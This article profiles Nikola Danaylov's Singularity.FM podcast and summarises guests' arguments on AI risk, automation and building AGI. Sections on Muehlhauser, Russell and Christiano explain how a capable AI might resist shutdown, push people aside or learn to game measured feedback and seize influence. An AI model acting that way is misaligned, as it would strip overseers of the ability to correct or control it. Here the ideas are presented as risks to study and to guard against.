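# Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.FM interviews on AGI, transhumanism and AI risk

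## Who Nikola Danaylov is and how Singularity.FM works

Nikola Danaylov is a Bulgarian-born writer, speaker and podcaster who lives in Toronto. Since 2009 he has run Singularity Weblog, a site about artificial intelligence and the future of humanity. Since 2010 he has also hosted its companion podcast, Singularity.FM, originally called Singularity 1on1, where he goes by "Socrates". In long interviews, he asks scientists, novelists, entrepreneurs and philosophers what they think of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. His guests have included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI.

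Most of the record of the programme is on Danaylov's own site, which also advertises him as a keynote speaker, so its superlatives may be promotional.

### From Bulgaria to the weblog

Danaylov moved to Canada in 1998, according to the biography in his fundraising appeal, *Singularity 1on1 Launches Crowd-Funding Campaign* (2012). He took a first degree in political science, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto and a master's in political science at York University, where he wrote a thesis titled "Hacking Destiny: Critical Security at the Intersection of Human and Machine Intelligence". As the title suggests, he came to AI through security studies rather than computing. The show notes to *Nikola Danaylov on the Future Grind Podcast* (2018) describe how he went from serving in the Bulgarian armed forces to studying drone warfare, and then the singularity. After the master's,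 he could not find a job and started the blog.

In the summer of 2011, Danaylov completed the Graduate Studies Program at Singularity University in California on a full scholarship. Mind Matters (2021), an online magazine about natural and artificial intelligence, describes the school as an unaccredited university founded by Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Danaylov later criticised the school publicly.

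Danaylov's first podcast interview probably dates from the late spring or summer of 2010, though his own pages give conflicting dates. The About page of Singularity Weblog dates his interviews from 2009, the year the weblog itself began. Play Podcasts' directory listing for *Singularity.FM* has the show running since 2015, but it also counts 183 episodes in that year alone, so the back catalogue was evidently added to a new feed then. The evidence for 2010 is better. In September 2012 Danaylov said the show was two and a half years old. The weblog's post index also labels a conversation with James Harvey, a contributor to the site, as the first podcast interview, and places it a few posts after an item on Craig Venter's "recent" creation of synthetic life, which was news in May 2010.

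Danaylov writes in *Why I Call Myself Socrates* (2015) that he did not deliberately choose the name. People had called him a contrarian, a misfit and a gadfly for as long as he could remember, and Socrates was the one person he knew of who fitted nearly all the labels. Socrates also refused to become a "sophist", a seller of wisdom, and lived on the generosity of his followers, as Danaylov says he has largely done himself.

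The name also stands for his method of questioning people to draw out their ideas. He describes the site as a symposium where visitors give birth to their own views. Stephen Arnold, an online search specialist and former guest, endorsed this approach in ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016), writing that the weblog's value may lie less in its answers than in its questions. His praise closely resembles the site's own slogan.

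### Seventeen definitions of one word

The word "singularity" in the programme's title has no settled meaning. Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) begins with dictionary definitions. In mathematics, a singularity is a value at which a function has no derivative, and in physics it is a region of spacetime where gravity makes matter infinitely dense, as in a black hole. The article then lists uses of the idea in technology, in rough chronological order. The earliest is from 1847, when a magazine editor named R. Thornton, writing about a mechanical calculator, wondered whether improved machines might one day "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind".

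Two entries matter most. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, introduced the term "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine in 1983, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. A decade later Vinge described four ways it might happen: a computer "wakes up", a large network wakes up together with its users, people merge closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or biology improves the human brain directly.

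To bring some order to the list, Danaylov borrows a classification that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, proposed in 2007. It sorts the definitions into three schools:

- *Accelerating change*: technology improves at an ever faster but fairly regular rate, so one can extend the curve and forecast from it.
- *Event horizon*: once minds smarter than ours exist, prediction fails, because we cannot foresee what a smarter mind will do.
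- *Intelligence explosion*: minds improve the technology that makes minds, and the feedback produces a sudden surge in intelligence.

Yudkowsky's point was that many of these definitions, which people often conflate, contradict one another. Kurzweil's and Vinge's are an example. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a coming era when "the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its effects so far-reaching, that people's lives are permanently altered. Vinge calls it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe what follows, including the effects on business models and death. If Vinge is right, this is unjustified, because the trend line is one of the models that no longer work. Kurzweil's smooth curve is also hard to reconcile with Good's abrupt upswing.

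People also disagree about what the word covers. Michael Anissimov, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, wanted it to mean only greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress, and expressly ruled out life extension and biotechnology. Some of the seventeen hardly count as definitions. Good never used the term, and the passage from Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", describes a gradual slide into dependence on machines, with no decisive moment.

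Danaylov prefers what he calls the original Vingean definition, as inspired by Good, because it keeps both the self-improving superintelligence and the break in predictability. (Superintelligence here means an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field.) He differs from Yudkowsky on one detail, placing Vinge in the intelligence explosion school as well as the event horizon one. He also qualifies the attempt to define the singularity, writing that we do not know what it is or will be and that we use the term "to show (or hide) our own ignorance". He leaves the seventeenth definition blank and invites readers to supply their own.

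### How the interviews work

Danaylov chooses guests more out of curiosity than for their expertise in AI. They include computer scientists and transhumanists (people who think humanity should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death). Many guests reject the premise of the show. Singularity Weblog's post index includes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier calling the singularity a religion for geeks, the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis arguing that nobody can simulate a brain, and the physicist Richard Jones discussing his book *Against Transhumanism*. Others, such as the relationship therapist Esther Perel, have only a loose connection to the subject. In recent years he has turned more often to historians, philosophers and people who study storytelling. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach have each appeared at least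 three times.

His site credits him with interviewing more than 300 people, which is probably too high. Play Podcasts counts 335 episodes, but not all of them are interviews. Of the fifty episodes numbered 184 to 233 on Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Podcast* page, about ten are readings of his own essays, a Thanksgiving message, a television debate, or other people's interviews with him. One more was an April Fools' prank in which a comedian posed as a physicist who could prove that the universe is a simulation. His 2012 figures show a similar ratio, with over 90 episodes and 70 interviews. If about a fifth of the whole catalogue is other material, he has published about 270 interviews, with fewer different guests.

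The median episode lasts an hour, and most run between 45 minutes and an hour and a half. The historian Ada Palmer's third appearance, in February 2026, ran for just over three hours. In the notes to *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (2016), an interview in which he was the subject, Danaylov calls these long conversations a deliberate "anti-TED-type format", in contrast to TED's short, polished talks. The length gives guests time to work through an argument and the host time to object to it.

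Danaylov began by interviewing guests over Skype and, as money allowed, moved to filming them in person. By September 2012 he was receiving invitations to record around the world but turning most of them down for lack of funds. In the following years he visited and filmed Alcor, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a group of science fiction writers in Seattle. By 2016 he had about 250 hours of video, and for a time he released his videos in black and white.

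How hard Danaylov pushes his guests varies a good deal. He described his second interview with the economist Robin Hanson, in early 2013, as the programme's most vigorous debate up to then, and titled it "Social Science or Extremist Politics in Disguise?!" Hanson nevertheless came back in 2016 to discuss *The Age of Em*, which Danaylov called "the best worst book I have read in a very long while". Danaylov also told Lincoln Cannon, president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, that science and religion exclude each other, and gave him an episode to argue otherwise. A reader's review that Danaylov reproduces in *Buy The Book* praises his readiness to ask "both the hard and the dummy questions", which seems a fair description of his manner.

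In other interviews Danaylov is more enthusiastic. In December 2025 Jad Tarifi, the head of Integral AI, came on to announce what he said was the foundation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. In his episode notes, available on Play Podcasts, Danaylov called the claim credible and wrote that he could not stop saying "Wow". He relayed Tarifi's account of the system at length and cited no outside test of it.

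Some questions come up with every guest. The fullest summary of a single episode is *Jamais on Singularity 1 on 1* (2012), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. According to this summary, the futurist Jamais Cascio first described how he became a generalist and what he had studied. He then gave his opinion of the singularity and the community around it, complained that inventors rarely consider the ethics and politics of what they make, and compared human augmentation with mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer.

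Other episodes follow much the same course. Vinge talked about his early life and then the singularity. The philosopher Max More went from his early life to transhumanism and his work as head of Alcor. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, came to talk about freedom and surveillance but also gave his views on AI, the singularity and transhumanism. The notes for a November 2025 conversation with the journalist Jacob Ward still follow this pattern. They begin with who Ward is and how a technology reporter came to care about the psychology of choice, then turn to the thesis of his book, and then to what a "choice" is.

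A listener usually hears where guests came from, how they define their main term, what they think of the singularity, and what they think people ought to do. Many episode titles are commands, such as "Question Everything", "Reject Apathy!" and "Be Skeptical!", which suggests that Danaylov ends interviews by asking for advice. Since about 2020 he has also asked about the power of stories to shape what societies do. Because he asks everyone the same questions, anyone studying the archive can compare the answers of people who would never share a stage.

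### Money and audience

Danaylov offers the interviews for free and relies on donations. In 2012 he asked his readers whether the site should carry advertising. In *Why I Call Myself Socrates*, he says he has since failed or refused to earn money from advertising, a paywall, membership fees or a corporate sponsor, and has turned down several partnerships, offers to buy the site and ideas for television shows.

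The first campaign, on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo in September 2012, sought $30,000 to produce the next thirty episodes. Danaylov headed his report on the result "We May Not Have The Quantity (Yet), But We Certainly Have The Quality", which does not sound like a target met. The second, in August 2016, was more of an ultimatum. In *Make or Break the Singularity 1on1* (2016) he set out what each sum would buy:

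- Below $50,000, he would probably stop blogging and podcasting and find another living.
- $50,000 would pay for an audio-only show with no travel.
- $100,000 would keep the filmed, in-person interviews going.
- $200,000 would add a three-camera setup and put all past episodes under a Creative Commons licence, free for anyone to reuse.
- $300,000 would cover several years of travel to interview anyone anywhere, and free licensing of future episodes too.

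He ran this campaign on the platform Konoz. Its co-founder, Federico Pistono, had been a guest on the show and interviewed Danaylov to promote the appeal. The podcast survived and was still adding episodes in 2026. Danaylov also earns money as a keynote speaker and consultant, and in 2026 he and Thomas Hamelryck offered a course of eight live lectures for €100. The interviews have stayed free of sponsors, but they also advertise his speaking business.

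The audience figures nearly all come from Danaylov.

| Date | Episodes | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | over 90 | over 100,000 YouTube views, 260,000 audio downloads, 2,000 email and RSS subscribers |
| August 2016 | 200 | 4 million views on YouTube and iTunes; "well over 100,000 people per month" |
| Mid-2026 | 335 | over 3,000 newsletter subscribers |

Only the 2026 episode count comes from a third party, Play Podcasts. ArnoldIT repeats the four million figure, describing it as downloads, but Arnold got the number from a conversation with Danaylov. The figures also measure different things, so they show growth but not how much. The newsletter's modest readership suggests a small core of committed followers and a much larger number of people who watched an interview because they had searched for Kurzweil or Chomsky.

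Danaylov claims that Singularity.FM is "the world's first and most influential" podcast on the singularity. The World Transformed, another futurist podcast, introduced him in similar words, but the introduction reads like a biography he supplied. It also credits Yampolskiy with the nickname Danaylov likes to quote, "the Larry King of the Singularity", after the American television interviewer. Yampolskiy is well placed to judge, but he is also one of Singularity.FM's most frequent guests.

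One case offers firmer evidence of influence. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, appeared on the podcast to discuss his book *Whiplash*. In 2018 Ito interviewed Danaylov about the Transhumanist Manifesto, which Danaylov had written years earlier, and afterwards published a long article on transhumanism in *WIRED*. Danaylov says Ito told him the interview had inspired the article. IEET also listed Danaylov as an affiliated scholar in 2016. Danaylov has a respectable standing as a well-connected interviewer in a small field, but "most influential" overstates it considerably.

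### A weblog that argues with itself

Singularity Weblog publishes essays by Danaylov and others, and he lets them contradict one another. In 2014 a contributor writing as Singularity Utopia coined the term "Hawking Fallacy", after the physicist Stephen Hawking, for what the essay called "ridiculous and illogical" warnings of threats from AI and aliens. The site soon ran a reply. "The Hawking Fallacy Argued" granted that the optimistic picture was appealing but objected that hoping for an outcome does not affect whether it happens. In 2012 the site had published "Utopia is Inevitable!" and "Utopia?! Get real!" close together. Danaylov's stated policy is to offer his opinion with "no claim on its superiority".

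A drawback of the policy is that an essay that declares utopia certain gets the same platform as a careful one, and newcomers have little help telling them apart. But the policy also means that readers can't infer a position on AI risk from the site as a whole, and that an essay's appearance there is no evidence that Danaylov agrees with it.

The blog also reviews science fiction films, which Danaylov judges largely by what they teach audiences to expect of technology. He disliked Ridley Scott's *Prometheus* for sending "all the wrong messages". He called *Transcendence* "pretty decent" and credited it with improving on the usual story of killer machines and people punished for their pride.

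### The book

*Conversations with the Future: 21 Visions for the 21st Century* is a book of selected interviews from the show. It has 502 pages, and the imprint is CreateSpace, Amazon's self-publishing service. A bookseller's listing for *Conversations with the Future* (2017) dates the paperback to 21 January 2017, though the year is often given as 2016. Ten days later, Danaylov posted the introduction on his site as *Why the Future adds 0* (2017). He explains there that he cut and edited the conversations to fit a book, and that the full recordings are online. The introduction counts twenty visionaries and invites the reader to join them, so the twenty-first vision in the title is presumably the reader's.

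The introduction opens with a legend about a king who loses a game of chess and must pay in rice, with one grain on the first square and double the number on each square after it. Square *n* therefore holds 2ⁿ⁻¹ grains, and the whole board about 18 quintillion. (Danaylov mistakenly puts a billion grains on the fortieth square, where the rule gives about 550 billion.) He concludes that the future will "add a 0" to our civilisation rather than add one, making it ten times what it was, with ten times the information and ten times the dangers. The factor of ten is figurative, and neither the legend nor the text around it gives any measurement of how fast real technology is growing.

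Danaylov advises people to respond to acceleration by slowing down, deciding what they want in the long run, and working backwards from that to a plan, whereas most people try to work faster. He declines to supply the plan himself. He says the title of the book based on Singularity.FM omits the word "singularity" because any single concept, however powerful, is like a pair of coloured glasses, useful to put on now and then but unwise to wear all the time.

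## Interviews on the dangers of advanced AI

Danaylov has asked guests about the dangers of AI since the programme's second episode, in 2010. His episode notes list the topics but rarely the guests' answers, so the arguments are easier to follow in the guests' own writing. Most of them fear what the machines would do to people, though Hugo de Garis fears that people will kill one another over the machines first.

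### A war over whether to build gods

De Garis ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University in China until he retired in 2010. Danaylov had long wanted him as a guest and interviewed him over Skype for 90 minutes. The episode, *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), has the subtitle "Are We Building Gods or Terminators?", which echoes one of de Garis's slogans. De Garis predicts a war in the second half of this century over "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines so much more intelligent than humans that he calls them godlike.

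*The Artilect War* (2008) sets out his premises, starting with hardware. De Garis extrapolates Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to predict devices that store one bit on each atom by about 2020. A handheld object would then hold 10²⁴ bits. Each bit could switch in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, giving 10³⁹ operations a second, which he rounds up to 10⁴⁰. For the brain, he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second per connection, and gets 10¹⁶ signals a second. The handheld artilect would therefore be 10²⁴ times faster than a brain, and one the size of an asteroid 10³⁶ times faster.

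The rest of the argument is political. As household robots get cleverer every year, people start to ask whether to set a limit, and they split into camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, both as the next step in evolution and as a sort of religion for scientists. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might come to see humans as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans count them as enemies too. Commercial momentum and military rivalry between the United States and China keep the work going, so the Terrans cannot win by persuasion. They also cannot wait, since no human army could defeat an artilect, so they have to kill the Cosmists before one exists. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves.

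The logic of pre-emption is stronger than the numbers that accompany it. The predicted handheld device with 10²⁴ bits did not exist in 2020. De Garis also concedes that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's estimated speed and were still far from intelligent, so the huge ratios mean little without the neuroscience breakthroughs he expects. He predicts billions of deaths by extending a curve through the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead) and the two world wars (20 million, then 50 to 100 million). Two of the political premises also conflict. Rival defence ministries drive the building of artilects, but the Terrans begin their purge by seizing a world government, which would presumably have ended the rivalry.

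Danaylov and de Garis discussed the chances of surviving a fast or a slow "take-off", meaning AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The war de Garis predicts depends on a slow take-off, because people would have to live among ever smarter robots for years before they formed parties and stockpiled weapons. If a machine overtook us in a week, the Terrans would have no time to organise.

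De Garis's evidence that the public would divide evenly comes from votes at his own lectures, where the split over building artilects was usually between 60/40 and 40/60. The voters had chosen to hear a talk on artilects, and de Garis says most were highly ambivalent, which does not suggest they were ready to kill over the issue. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, apparently a copy of the Wikipedia article, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm dismissed the scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories".

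De Garis himself is ambivalent. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a later interview in which he still admired the grandeur of the project but doubted that anyone could keep control of self-improving machines.

### Disaster by default

Danaylov's second guest was Michael Anissimov, media director of the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Anissimov called the singularity the biggest challenge facing humanity. In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* (2010), Danaylov admits that he had "a long way to go" as an interviewer and credits Anissimov with carrying the episode.

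The Institute's reasoning went back to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from ours and how far those differences depend on its designers. On this view, greater intelligence does not make a machine kind, so somebody has to design it to be kind. The Institute called the result "Friendly AI".

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, made the case more bluntly in January 2012. *Luke Muehlhauser* (2012) reproduces Danaylov's favourite quotation from the interview, in which Muehlhauser predicts superhuman AI this century and adds, "By default, it will be disastrous for humanity."

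The words "by default" rest on an argument that was standard at the Institute. A machine with a harmless goal, such as calculating digits of pi, will do better if it has more energy and hardware and if nobody switches it off. People use energy and materials, and they may try to switch it off. A sufficiently capable machine therefore has a reason to push people aside, even without ill will, unless its goals include their welfare. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whom Danaylov also interviewed, had argued in 2008 that almost any goal leads to these same intermediate aims.

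Muehlhauser proposed giving the first superhuman AIs our goals. In a Reddit discussion reposted by Best of AMA, he said this meant solving two sets of mathematical problems: how to build an AI that can be made safe at all, and how to combine people's preferences and extrapolate from them what people would want in future. He asked Danaylov's listeners to donate or, if they were researchers, to help with the mathematics.

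Danaylov raised Muehlhauser's lack of a university degree and the familiar jibe that the singularity is a "religion for geeks". Both objections are about the people making the argument, and it could be sound whoever made it. (That Muehlhauser was raising money for his own employer is a reason to check the argument, and no more than that.)

The remedy has more serious problems. People's preferences conflict, and there may be no neutral way to add them up. Muehlhauser also assumed that programmers would write a machine's goals into it. Today's developers train their systems on data and feedback and can't simply insert a goal, so the worry remains but the 2012 solution is harder to apply. The default outcome is a disaster only if the machine becomes too powerful to correct before anyone notices that its goals are wrong.

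The Institute persuaded some influential people. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said the Institute's most important contribution was to point out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place. Tallinn later discussed existential risks, which threaten human extinction or permanent ruin, on Singularity.FM. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, was more cheerful. The title of his episode describes the future as wonderful "if we don't get whacked by the existential risks".

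### Understand it first, or don't build it

James Barrat came to the subject as a documentary film-maker. In *Our Final Invention* (2016), a blog post that shares the title of his 2013 book, he recalls interviewing Ray Kurzweil and Arthur C. Clarke in 2000. Kurzweil was relaxed about intelligent machines because "they'll be made by us". Clarke thought it "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind". In *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (2013), Danaylov writes that the conversation with Clarke changed Barrat's mind, and calls Barrat's book the most thorough case against Kurzweil he had read.

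Barrat argues that humans run the planet because they are its most intelligent species, and that they would therefore lose control to anything more intelligent. He adds that real intelligence is an unpredictable "black box", so nobody can count on anticipating problems. He concludes that AI has more in common with ballistic missiles than with video games. In *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he told Smithsonian Magazine that we need a science for understanding such machines before we share the planet with them.

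Danaylov's topics included how anyone could study AI before creating it. This question is difficult for Barrat because a science of superintelligent machines needs some to examine, and on his account even the first one may be too dangerous. Researchers can study weaker systems, but they can only hope that their findings apply to stronger ones.

The black box is also a weaker reason for fear than it sounds. A club player who can't predict a good chess program's next move can still confidently predict that it will win. The danger depends on the machine's aims, so Barrat needs Omohundro's argument about intermediate aims as much as Muehlhauser did.

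Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has given stronger warnings about AI with each appearance. In 2013 he talked about keeping an AI in a secure environment where people could benefit from it at less risk. In *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), he explained why he considers AGI research unethical. In *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2018), he held that progress can at best make AI "safer", never "safe". In 2024 he put the chance that AGI eventually destroys civilisation at almost 100%, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Danaylov introduced him in both 2015 and 2018 as a better John Connor, the resistance leader in the *Terminator* films.

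The 2015 notes give the ethical claim without the reasons for it, which Yampolskiy had set out earlier in the decade in a paper called *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*. Societies already restrict some research, such as human cloning, because of what it could do to its subjects. He argues that AGI research should be restricted too, for two reasons. A machine that can solve any problem and improve itself could outcompete people in every field, which puts all of humanity at risk. It might also be conscious, in which case experiments could make it suffer. He has no such objection to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

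That exemption is hard to police, because a general learning method developed for a narrow product may be just what an AGI project needs. A ban that only scrupulous researchers obey would also leave the work to everyone else. But most of the disagreement with Yampolskiy is about whether control is possible. Someone who thinks researchers can make AGI safe will weigh the risk against the diseases it might cure, and may well decide to go ahead, but those benefits hardly matter if Yampolskiy is right that researchers can't make it safe.

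### What if we succeed?

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thinks control is possible but that his field has defined its goal badly. *Stuart Russell on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) takes its subtitle from the question he puts to colleagues: "What if we succeed?" In *Interview with Stuart Russell*, he told the Psychology of Technology Institute that if we succeed without knowing how to control the systems, "we'll have a catastrophe".

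Russell calls the difficulty the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food. AI researchers have traditionally built machines that pursue a fixed objective supplied by people. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. It will also resist correction, because it can't achieve its objective if it is switched off.

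His alternative is a set of three principles, which Danaylov's notes call "Russell's 3 Laws". The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. The uncertainty matters most, and Russell and three Berkeley colleagues showed why in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the machine is considering a plan whose value to a person, *U*, it does not know. The expected value is E[*U*] if it acts without asking and 0 if it switches itself off. If it proposes the plan and lets the person veto it, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is at least as high as either alternative.

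If the plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth +2 on average. Asking first is worth +6, because the person blocks the bad cases. The machine's own goals therefore give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

The proof assumes that the person knows what is good for them. A machine loses its reason to defer if it models its owner as confused, or if it has no uncertainty left about *U*. People also often act against their own interests, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they want. A machine serving millions has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell and Danaylov also discussed provably safe systems, but a proof covers only the mathematical model of a system, and today's large neural networks are very hard to model.

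### How the warnings differ

De Garis differs from the others because the war he predicts would kill billions even if every artilect turned out to be harmless. Barrat, Muehlhauser and Russell all expect the damage to come from a capable machine with the wrong goal, and they differ mainly over the remedy. Yampolskiy shares their expectation but doubts that any remedy is reliable.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, combines parts of these in the essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well on what people can measure, which is different from helping those people, and that some models may learn to score well to gain influence. If enough of those models turned against humans at once, people might be unable to regain control.

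This is close to the King Midas problem, but worse, because nobody writes down a trained model's goal the way Midas stated his wish. The model may pick up an aim that its developers never intended and can't easily see. Russell's proposal doesn't obviously solve this, since a machine that learns from people's approval might learn to manipulate that approval.

### Robot rights and lost jobs

Other interviews deal with harms that don't require superintelligence. In 2012 Danaylov asked the bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn whether it was time to replace human rights with sentience rights. The law already distinguishes human beings from "persons", which include companies. The title of Glenn's episode, "Sentience Matters!", suggests that sentience is a better test than species for who should have rights, and by that test an AI that could feel would have a claim to them.

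Yampolskiy told Danaylov in 2015 that robot rights are misguided. He also thinks a conscious machine might suffer, so his position is consistent only if nobody builds one. Glenn's test is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels anything.

Danaylov has returned more often to technological unemployment. Singularity Weblog credits the term to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used it for a situation in which we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. Danaylov's 2017 interview at the DES2017 business conference was titled "We're All Truck Drivers Now". Truck driving was the stock example of a job about to disappear, and the title extends the threat to everyone else's.

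Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots* (2015), gives the argument for that extension. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and later to offices and shops. Ford argues that information technology affects all sectors at once, so this time workers may have no unaffected sector to move to. Workers are also customers, and if their wages disappear, so does the demand for what the machines produce. Ford therefore favours a guaranteed basic income.

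The venture capitalist Albert Wenger also supports a basic income, but for more hopeful reasons. In *World After Capital*, he argues that we are now short of attention rather than capital, and that a basic income would free people to spend their attention on things other than earning a living. He would also roll back intellectual property rights so that knowledge circulates more freely. The weblog also ran a piece that rejected basic income as a cheque "with nothing in return", and another that proposed universal employment and training instead.

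Aaron Benanav, who studies the history of unemployment and came on the show in 2020, agrees that there are too few good jobs but doubts that automation is the cause. If machines were replacing workers quickly, output per worker would have been rising quickly, but its growth in rich countries had slowed. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), Benanav blames a long slowdown in economic growth, which he traces to worldwide overcapacity in manufacturing. Workers who can't find factory jobs mostly end up in insecure, badly paid service jobs, so the result is underemployment more than mass unemployment.

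Ford and Wenger expect machines to produce plenty, leaving the problem of how to share it. If Benanav is right, an economy that barely grows would have to fund a basic income, and the same owners would still control investment. His productivity test is a good one, and it counts against the claim that automation had already caused the shortage of jobs by 2020, but it can't settle what happens once AI can do most of an office worker's job, which was Ford's main concern.

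## Interviews on whether human-level AI can be built

Most of these worries assume that somebody can build human-level AI. Danaylov has interviewed people who are trying to do it and people who think they will fail. The two camps often argue about different questions. Some of their claims are about what machines will be able to do, which anyone can eventually check, and others are about whether such a machine would really think or would teach us anything about thinking.

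### The builders

Ben Goertzel helped organise AGI as a research field in the 2000s. In *Ben Goertzel on AI and the Singularity* (2010), he and Danaylov discussed when AGI might arrive, whether software or hardware was delaying it, and humanity's chances of surviving it. Goertzel has answered these questions more fully elsewhere.

Goertzel doubts that any one technique will be enough. His design combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, which breeds programs by simulated natural selection. Calum Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, explains that nobody can simply join such systems together. Goertzel instead has all three contribute to one large knowledge graph, a map of how objects, events and ideas relate. He has worked this way since the late 1990s and thinks the approach hasn't been widely adopted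 because its mathematics is complicated and it is hard to scale up.

In the mid-2000s Goertzel argued in a talk that we could reach the singularity within a decade if we really tried. That condition makes the forecast hard to test, because he can blame any delay on a lack of effort. AI companies did eventually make the effort, but they built ever larger neural networks instead of his design.

He tells people who fear AGI that humanity has taken such gambles before. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will Superhuman AGI Be Our Friend or Foe?*, he compares building it to leaving the caves, speaking the first word and taking up farming, all done without a guarantee. But only the survivors of past gambles are around to cite them, and no earlier invention could outthink its inventors. Introducing him on the podcast *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira notes that he also argues AGI is more likely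 to benefit people if many groups develop it openly than if a few companies or armies control it. This argument addresses the fear that the wrong people will control AGI, but does little to address the fear, held by people like Yudkowsky, that nobody will control it.

Peter Voss, an engineer who had earlier taken a software company public on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to develop general intelligence and sell services based on it. Danaylov interviewed him twice in the spring of 2014. The first episode, *Peter Voss on AI* (2014), is subtitled "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!" Voss (2006) gave a practical reason for this view. He pointed out that biotechnology and nanotechnology let ever smaller groups do enormous damage, and argued that AGI could supply tools to prevent it. His argument holds only if those tools help defenders more than attackers.

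The second episode, *Peter Voss, Part 2* (2014), discussed whether higher intelligence can make us moral. Voss writes about "rational ethics". If people can work out by reason how they ought to live, better reasoning should improve their conduct. But many intelligent people use reason to get what they already want, and the Singularity Institute expected machines to do the same.

Jad Tarifi, who had spent nearly a decade at Google, first appeared in December 2024 and claimed that "we now have all the ingredients for AGI" (*Dr. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI*, 2024). A year later he returned to say that his company had combined them. Danaylov describes the system in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?* (2025). Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting text. Tarifi's model is supposed to compress what it learns into abstract concepts and work out the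 details again when it needs them. It is also supposed to keep learning by planning, acting, turning the results into training data and "dreaming" to consolidate its memories. It is then supposed to update its own weights (the numbers that store what a network has learned) without catastrophic forgetting, a common failure in which a network loses earlier skills. To keep the model safe, Tarifi wants it to simulate possible futures and choose whatever most increases people's collective freedom.

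Integral AI announced "the world's first AGI-capable model" in a press release and judged it by three criteria of its own:

- *Autonomous skill learning*: the system teaches itself new skills in unfamiliar domains, with no existing dataset and no human help.
- *Safe and reliable mastery*: it learns without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
- *Energy efficiency*: learning a skill takes no more energy than a person would need to learn it.

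According to the release, robots learned new skills in real-world settings without supervision. The release does not include which skills they learned, how long they took or how much energy they used. The energy use would have been easy to report from a meter reading, and anyone could have compared it with a person's. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 2 kilowatt-hours in 100 hours of practice, and the whole body uses roughly 10.

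There is almost no outside evidence for the claim. HostZealot's *Japanese Startup Claims Creation of AGI* found nothing objective to support it beyond the company's own release. *Tokyo Startup Claims It Built A Brain Inspired AGI That Teaches Itself*, a post on the community site Skool, noted the lack of a peer-reviewed paper, open benchmarks or independent verification. These are minor sources, but nothing in the release gives reason to doubt them. "AGI-capable" is a careful phrase, and Tarifi says in the release that the model is "still in its infancy", so the announcement could be true of a system that can't yet do very much. Danaylov has since removed the word "Breaking" from the start of his headline.

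### Minsky and Chomsky on what success would show

Marvin Minsky called the Turing test "a joke" in a half-hour interview with Danaylov at a Toronto conference in June 2013. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator converses in writing with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which. Minsky said Turing offered it as one way to evaluate a machine and never meant it to decide whether the machine was really intelligent.

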